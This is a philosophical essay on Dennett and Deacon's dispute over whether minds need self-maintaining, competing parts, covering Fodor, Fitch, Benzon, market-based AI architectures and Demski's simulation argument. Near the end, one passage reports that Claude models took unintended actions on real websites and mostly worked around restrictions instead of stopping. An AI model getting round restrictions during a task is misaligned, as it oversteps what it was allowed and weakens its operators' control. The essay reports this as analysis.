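Fodor objects to the argument's step from energy to meaning. He agrees with Deacon that computations in themselves aren't about anything. Deacon attributes this to the lack of an interpreter, but Fodor thinks the reason may be the lack of causal connections to the world. A computer can't think about the weather, he writes, but perhaps a robot could, if the computer were properly embedded in the robot and the robot in the world. Such a robot would still be parasitic, since it would need people to charge it and replace its worn parts,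 but its thoughts would be about the weather.

Deacon could answer that tree rings have causal connections to the weather too. For the robot to think that it is raining, it must be able to be wrong about the rain, and something counts as a mistake only relative to some purpose. The argument then depends on where the robot gets its purposes, and whether borrowed ones are enough. Fodor doesn't settle this. He finds it hard to believe that explaining the mind takes "heavy-duty stuff about thermodynamic equilibria", and says that Deacon never explains why it should. But he also admits that he began to skip, and then skipped a lot, so his claim about what Deacon never explains isn't very reliable.

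The last claim, that self-repair can't be added later, has the least support. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger captures energy in a small way, and its makers didn't have to change how it maps a room. Deacon would presumably reply that this addition leaves every part of the machine as dependent as before, whereas in an animal the parts that do the work also keep themselves alive. That is a real difference in architecture, but he needs to show that intelligence depends on it. In Oxford, Dennett tried to make the claim plausible by appealing to neurons "looking for work", but the plasticity experiments give it little support because simpler explanations also fit them.

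Dennett made a weaker charge in the same lecture that is easier to defend. A programmer who writes a chess program relies on electricity from the wall and postpones the question of metabolism. Dennett called this "a gamble". It may well succeed, but researchers who work this way are assuming that energy and repair make no difference to the rest of the design, and most of them have never argued for that assumption.

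### Enlightenment and Romantic

In late 2013 Dennett gave two verdicts on Deacon's book that seem at first to conflict. In Oxford he called it "a very important book even though I don't agree with it at all". His review, "Aching Voids and Making Voids", appeared that December in the Quarterly Review of Biology, according to Tufts University's list of his writings, *Publications*. The blogger Mtraven, who quotes from the review in *romantic science or something missing* (2014), reports that Deacon had shifted Dennett's views so far in what Dennett calls the Romantic direction that he was "re-examining fundamental working assumptions".

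In the review, Dennett divides thinkers about life and mind into two camps, Enlightenment and Romantic, though he says no labels for them are entirely apt. He puts Darwin, Turing, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Richard Dawkins and himself in the Enlightenment camp. The Romantics include the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Francisco Varela, the physicist Roger Penrose, and the philosophers Searle, Fodor and Thomas Nagel. In Oxford, Dennett summed up the Romantic complaint that artificial intelligence misses some wonderful essence of life and mind. He said he had long been "inoculated" against this complaint, but that Deacon had new arguments.

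Dennett had already written the review when he gave the lecture, since he told the audience that an embargo kept him from posting it. He was therefore re-examining his own assumptions in the same few months that he rejected Deacon's conclusions. He still listed himself on the Enlightenment side. When he explained in Oxford how he had let a computer stand in for Shannon's receiver, he added that the idea was "still very plausible".

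Dennett therefore seems to have changed his view only slightly. Deacon persuaded him that leaving out energy and repair is risky and might lead designers to the wrong kind of architecture. He still thought that minds are machines, and in 2017 he still had no objection in principle to silicon. Mtraven thought the shift "a pretty big deal" from such a prominent materialist, but Dennett had held since 2008 that a neuron's needs matter to how brains work.

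The two camps don't help much in measuring the distance. Dennett puts the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman with the Enlightenment, although in Oxford he had named Edelman among those who insist that brains aren't computers. Fodor is on the Romantic side and disliked Deacon's book. Mtraven objects that Varela and Gould would not have liked being listed with Rupert Sheldrake, whose theories most biologists reject. Mtraven also suggests that people who feel that the mechanical picture leaves something out may have quite different ideas about what is missing.

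### Software and living tissue

In May 2014 the journal Physics of Life Reviews published Fitch's *Toward a computational framework for cognitive biology*, with comments by other scholars. Dennett used the occasion to say which part of the computer model he was keeping.

Fitch calls single neurons "powerful tree-shaped computers" and wants the theory of computation to connect neuroscience with psychology and the study of animals. But he opposes the autonomy thesis, the view that one can study the mind's programs without caring what they run on. Its supporters often reason that the mind is like a Turing machine, and that one can build a Turing machine out of almost anything, so we learn little from studying the material. Fitch replies that human language, the ability whose computational demands linguists understand best, needs a far weaker device, and he sees no good reason to think that vision,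 music or the control of movement needs more. He argues that construction and speed become central with weaker devices.

This is a good reason to look at the brain when working out which limited device it is, but it doesn't justify abolishing the distinction between program and machine, because engineers can also build a limited device out of many materials. A pocket calculator and a set of gears can both add. For the stronger conclusion, Fitch relies on his earlier point about cells. Neurons change their form, and learning consists largely of such changes, so there is no fixed hardware on which a program could run. He concludes that the mind is not a program running on the brain, because the living, changing tissue constitutes the mind.

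Dennett (2014) agreed in his two-page comment, *The software/wetware distinction*, that neurons are complex and modify themselves, but he used their plasticity as an argument for keeping the distinction. In his view, plasticity gives the brain something like a computer's ability to take on an unlimited variety of temporary roles. A virtual machine is a computer made of software that runs on another machine, as when a Macintosh runs programs written for Windows. Dennett's examples of virtual machines in the brain are long division, speaking French, flying a plane and sight-reading Mozart. He says learning "installs" each of them in neurons whose own talents must be taken into account. Once installed, a virtual machine shapes the whole brain so strongly that one can predict and explain what a person does at the level of the virtual machine.

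Long division is his best case. Someone who knows the method and has to divide 91 by 7 will ask how many sevens go into 9, write 1, put the remainder of 2 in front of the next digit, 1, to make 21, and find that 7 goes into 21 three times. An observer can predict these steps, and the likely mistakes, without knowing anything about the person's neurons. Two people with very different brains will go through the same steps. Fitch's account of living tissue does not make this level of explanation less real.

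Fitch published a response to the comment. William Benzon, who had also objected to feral neurons, sided with Fitch in *Dennet’s WRONG* (2015). He agrees with Dennett that nobody will understand the brain by studying only the level of neurons, but thinks that talk of software only hides how little we know about the levels above. He argues that one can wipe a program from a computer without harming the hardware, but no one could remove a person's knowledge of Basque or Chinese history without changing anything else. Learning also narrows what a brain can do next, which is why a new language is harder for an adult than for a child.

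These are real differences between a brain and a laptop, but they don't depend on living tissue. It is also hard to remove a single fact from a trained artificial neural network, which runs on ordinary chips, because training spreads what the network learns over many connections. Benzon's example is therefore evidence against picturing a skill as a separate file, but it doesn't settle whether the skill has its own level of description.

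Benzon makes a stronger point when he asks what the term "virtual machine" adds. Dennett could have just said "program", and on a stricter usage the virtual machine would be a general one for arithmetic or sight-reading, with long division as one routine of the first and playing Mozart as one application of the second. Benzon also notes that Dennett put "implementing" and "installed" in quotation marks in 2014 but wrote of installing memes without them in 2009. He thinks Dennett knew that the words no longer quite fitted. In engineering, a virtual machine also shields a program from the hardware, so that the program behaves the same on different computers. Human skills have much less of this protection. Arithmetic, for example, is harder without sleep.

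Dennett had reason to keep the computer vocabulary because his theory of culture depends on it. In Oxford he described memes as software that turns a brain full of clueless neurons into a mind like that of the architect Antoni Gaudí. This requires something to pass from one brain to another more or less intact. Long division does, because schools teach it step by step. Sight-reading Mozart is a worse example, because a teacher can pass on the notation and some fingerings, but each pianist has to work out the rest with their own hands and ears.

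## What the revision implies for AI architectures

Dennett objects to how computers distribute resources among their parts and control them. Software shares out processor time as freely as the hardware shares out power. Control comes from above, with a program called a scheduler giving the next turn to the process with the highest priority while the rest wait. The parts are also nearly identical. In Oxford, Dennett mentioned that the roboticist Rodney Brooks was building a room-sized computer out of switches and solenoids as a hobby, and had found that the hardest job was making the larger components alike enough to work together.

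In Dennett's view, a brain differs from a conventional computer because no two neurons are alike, each has to work for the resources it needs, and they settle matters by bargaining rather than by central command. He knew that parts of a program often compete, but he called these contests friendly because a central controller chooses the contestants, declares a winner and dismisses them all. He called centrally controlled systems "Politburo architectures", a term he borrowed from the computer scientist Eric Baum that refers to the committee that ruled the Soviet Union.

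### A queue and a market

Suppose a household robot has three software modules, Map, Grip and Talk, and a processor that can run only one at a time. In every round, the modules bid for the processor. Map bids 3, Grip bids 2 and Talk bids 1.

Under a scheduler, the bids only set the order in which modules run. Map runs first, then Grip, then Talk, and then it is Map's turn again. A module that loses a bid only has to wait, so Talk would still get every third turn even if its output were useless for years.

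In a market, each module starts with 4 credits and pays 1 credit of rent per round. The winner also pays its bid, then earns 5 credits if its work is useful, as Map's always is. Map bids 3 credits, so it gains 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 credit per round, while each of the others loses 1.

| Module | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Grip | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
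| Talk | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

After the fourth round, the market deletes Grip and Talk. Both systems have bidding, but only in the second does losing use up the credits needed to win later rounds. This is why Dennett could admit that computers have bidding mechanisms and still call the result "an orderly queue, not a struggle for life". If Grip can change its behaviour, doing so before its credits run out could prevent its deletion. It might clear a doorway on Map's route in return for a share of Map's earnings, which is the kind of deal Dennett imagines between neurons.

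The market has a cost too. The robot can no longer pick anything up, because Grip was useful but never the highest bidder.

### Three claims of different strength

Dennett's contrast can support a modest claim about AI or much bolder ones, and he was more confident of some than others. He plainly asserted that AI architectures had been too orderly. He said in Oxford that even the best ones he knew were "too disciplined, too polite, too bureaucratic".

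Dennett only tentatively suggested that creativity needs an economy of competing parts. In the Edge talk, this idea was part of his speculation about feral neurons and concerned only how people came to differ from other animals. In Oxford, he went further and said that such an economy might be a prerequisite for any truly creative, open-ended intelligence, which would include artificial minds.

Dennett's boldest claim is that a machine has no reason to care about anything if its parts risk nothing. He wrote in 2008 that a computer "doesn't have to care" because its internal economy has no built-in risks or opportunities. He stated this without hedging, but he was more tentative in his suggestion that people dimly sense it when they say a computer could never care. However, "doesn't have to" is weaker than "can't", and he was describing computers as engineers built them at the time.

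### Machines built as markets

Harry Klopf, a researcher for the US Air Force, proposed something close to the selfish neuron long before Dennett did. In his 1982 book *The Hedonistic Neuron*, excitation acts as a reward for a neuron and inhibition as a punishment. When the neuron fires, the connections that helped make it fire are briefly open to change. They grow stronger if reward follows and weaker if punishment follows.

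Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, then at the University of Massachusetts, explored Klopf's theory in a project that led them to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. But they usually gave one reward signal to the whole system. The field kept Klopf's idea of a learner that wants something but mostly dropped his idea that each neuron is such a learner.

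Another line of work kept the self-interested parts. In the Edge talk, Dennett praised the computer scientist John Holland for his example of New York, where one can buy gefilte fish or saddles without a state bureaucracy to arrange the supply. Holland had also built a small economy in software, in which simple rules bid for the right to act. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces the line from Holland's system through Jürgen Schmidhuber's work to Baum's. Schmidhuber let the agents set their own bids and kept the total credit constant. Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, added strict property rights. *Stochastic Market Games* (2022) dates the machine to 1999 and notes that its agents could invest in their own descendants.

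*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee et al., 2001) describes a later version. Each agent has a rule, one possible action, a bid and some wealth. The highest bidder "owns" the world, pays its bid to the previous owner and acts. An agent can therefore profit without finishing a task if it leaves the world in a state that others will pay for. Agents with enough wealth create offspring, and all agents pay a tax on the computing time they use. Earlier versions removed any agent that ran out of money.

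Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in 2000 that such an economy, starting from random code, learned to solve almost every problem in a block-stacking set with target stacks 200 blocks high. The methods they compared it with could handle stacks of at most eight blocks.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. Each agent is a set of instructions to the same model about when to step forward and what to do. The agents bid, pay each other and pay rent, and the system deletes those that go bankrupt. It sets each new agent's bid slightly above its strongest rival's, so that the agent gets at least one trial. On a set of mathematics problems, agents restricted to short outputs averaged 43.9 percent across runs, below the 51.9 percent scored by a single unrestricted agent. In the best run, they improved from 15.9 percent to 57.0 percent.

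The economy itself seems to matter, since raising the rent, or raising or lowering the rewards, reduced the average to between 39.0 and 41.8. On questions about company finances, the system's score rose from 45 to 60 percent, while agents that debated without a market reached 50 percent.

This matches Dennett's picture much better than a scheduler does, with two reservations. When an agent goes bankrupt, the system deletes a set of instructions, but the model that carried them out keeps running. The researchers also switch off all payments, rent and deletion before the final test, so the agents that competition shaped can do the work without being at any risk.

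Markets may also resemble ordinary neural networks more than Dennett's contrast implies. If a baker gets 1.5 loaves from each extra kilo of flour and sells them at £2 each, that kilo is worth £3 to the baker, and the miller can use the £3 to work out what wheat is worth. In general, if an agent turns inputs x into outputs y that sell at prices p, the most it should offer per unit for a little more of input i is Σⱼ pⱼ ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, uses the same rule to pass information about errors back from layer to layer.

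Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that a market can perform the same calculation as a common type of neural network. In their proof, however, only the agents that match the network's layers have any wealth, so no other agent can outbid them. The result shows that markets are general enough to include neural networks, but not that neural networks contain competing agents.

Other researchers have looked for alliances inside existing language models. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) treats the units of three models as players in a game that prefer some partners to others, and finds stable coalitions. Removing a coalition reduced performance on unfamiliar data three to five times as much as removing a comparison group. Most coalitions vanished or split from one layer to the next. In this respect they resemble Dennett's shifting alliances, but the units gain nothing by joining, and the game is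 only a way to find which units work together. Agents with needs of their own are closer to what he had in mind. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a system of sub-agents that each learn to satisfy one need and compete to choose the next action.

### Original mathematics from obedient parts

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are a harder test of the claim about creativity, because their units don't have to compete for anything. The artificial neurons in a large language model follow the same few rules, and the chips supply power whether or not a given neuron contributes. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had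 worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The proof refutes the idea that original thought requires parts that struggle for their own survival during the thinking. Dennett hoped to explain "thinking outside the box", among other abilities, and a new construction for a problem that specialists had failed to solve is a good example of it, though a defender of the idea could say that people supplied the problem and that open-ended creativity includes finding problems worth solving.

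A mathematical proof by a computer doesn't affect Dennett's explanation of human creativity. People might have become creative because their neurons grew more competitive, even if machines can become creative another way. The objections to feral neurons come from biology.

Competition may also help to make a creative machine, since training is itself a form of selection. Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a chapter of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, suggests that a connection in a developing brain lasts if it helps the receiving cell predict what comes next. The chapter describes backpropagation in the same terms, because backpropagation strengthens connections that improve predictions and weakens those that don't.

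Training a neural network only partly resembles natural selection. In natural selection, variants arise and the unsuccessful ones die out, whereas backpropagation calculates how each connection should change. A connection whose strength falls to zero usually stays in the network, and further training can strengthen it again. Selection in the ordinary sense does occur when engineers abandon a poor model or keep the best of many attempted answers, but they are choosing among whole models or answers. This is consistent with the claim that creativity needs selection somewhere, but that claim gives a designer no reason to make the smallest parts compete.

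Dennett's complaint about excessive order has held up better. The programmers of good old-fashioned AI decided what each box in a flow chart would do, whereas the units in a language model acquire their roles in training. The hardware, however, is as orderly as ever, and its parts are as alike as Brooks described.

A system can still behave in unintended ways when each of its parts works as designed. Dennett said in 2013 that nobody has to worry about one part of a laptop "going rogue". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

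Dennett's remark was about a part acting against the rest of the machine. In these incidents, the chips worked as designed, and the system as a whole did what its operators didn't want. A machine can therefore act against its operators' wishes without having feral neurons. The incidents also don't show that Claude cared about anything, because a system can get around an obstacle to finish a task without having anything of its own at stake.

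### Simulated competition and simulated temperature

The main objection to drawing any limit on computers from Dennett's contrast is that programmers can simulate competition on ordinary hardware. Abram Demski's essay *Questioning Computationalism* starts from this objection. Dennett's argument baffled Demski at first, because programmers have for decades used competition in genetic algorithms, which copy and alter the most successful candidate solutions.

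Dennett could accept much of this, since he objected to how computers allocate power and time, not to their being made of silicon. If bargaining between parts produces creativity, bargaining between software modules should produce it too. In the invented market above, Grip and Talk really do disappear.

Demski reports a reply from a colleague, Sahil, who is more concerned with caring than with creativity. In Sahil's example, someone in bed adjusts the blankets and window to stay comfortable. Without their knowledge, an alien superintelligence scans them and their surroundings down to the molecules and runs a perfect simulation on a computer that will fail if it overheats. The simulated person goes on adjusting the blankets, but their thoughts about temperature now refer to a simulated temperature, and nothing they do will cool the computer they depend on.

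Sahil concludes that computation is the wrong tool for understanding how a mind looks after itself, because the same program can run on many kinds of hardware. By the same reasoning, simulated neurons could compete for simulated sugar without doing anything to maintain the chips they run on.

Demski answers that someone could simply tell the simulated person about the computer. Sahil claims only that it would be hard for a mind to learn to look after new hardware, not that it would be impossible, though he expects it to be harder than Demski does. Another answer, from a commenter on the essay, is that the simulated person has the same drive to survive as before, because they will die in the simulation if the simulated temperature falls too far.

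These answers seem right. The thought experiment describes someone who doesn't know what keeps them alive, which is common. Sailors with scurvy had never heard of vitamin C, but they still cared about living.

A more practical point in Sahil's favour is that faithful simulation can take a lot of computing power. Demski notes that a computer needs to be much more powerful than an old games console to imitate it exactly. To fit into a living brain just as the original did, an artificial neuron would have to match the original's metabolism and rewiring as well as its signals. But an AI designer needs to reproduce all that only if metabolism matters to thinking, which is the point in dispute.

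Sahil also predicts that language models will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very wilfully. This is hard to test. A reply under the essay points out that any AI that hasn't replaced the whole human economy will still depend on people for something, so a sceptic can always say that the people are doing the important work.

### Machines that care

Dennett returned to the connection between risk and caring in *What Can We Do?*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He argued that robots can't make credible promises because, unlike people, they are too invulnerable to have much to lose by breaking them. Locking up an AI would hardly inconvenience it unless its makers had given it a wanderlust it couldn't switch off, and dismantling it wouldn't kill it if someone had kept a copy of its software. He didn't want engineers to make AIs more vulnerable, because he thought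 people need intelligent tools, not artificial conscious agents. His praise of competitive brains was therefore not a recommendation to build machines that struggle for life.

The problem in the 2008 version was that a computer's parts had nothing to lose, while in the 2019 version it was that the whole machine had nothing to lose. Either can be true without the other. A planetary rover with a failing battery may be in danger although its power supply treats every circuit alike, and a secure company can employ people who are all afraid of losing their jobs. Demski remarks in a note to the essay that the concerns of many little animals don't automatically become the concerns of the larger creature they make up. Dennett would need to explain how a neuron's hunger becomes, for example, a person's concern for a child, and the suggestion that neurons buy influence with dopamine doesn't explain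 it. The 2019 version avoids this difficulty because it requires the machine itself to have something to lose.

Dennett's condition that an AI must not be able to switch off its own wanderlust matters in practice. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a software agent that could refill its own artificial need did worse than one with no such signal. A modest penalty for refilling restored its performance. Antikythera describes a similar failure, the Dark Room problem, in which a system whose only goal is to predict its own future could sit in the dark, predict that nothing will happen, and always be right. Living things mostly avoid this because they get hungry, and predicting hunger doesn't relieve it.

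An artificial need can therefore keep a machine at work if the machine must give something up to satisfy it. Dennett's story of the sleeper and the robot is already a reply to the objection that a machine doesn't really care if its programmer chose the need.
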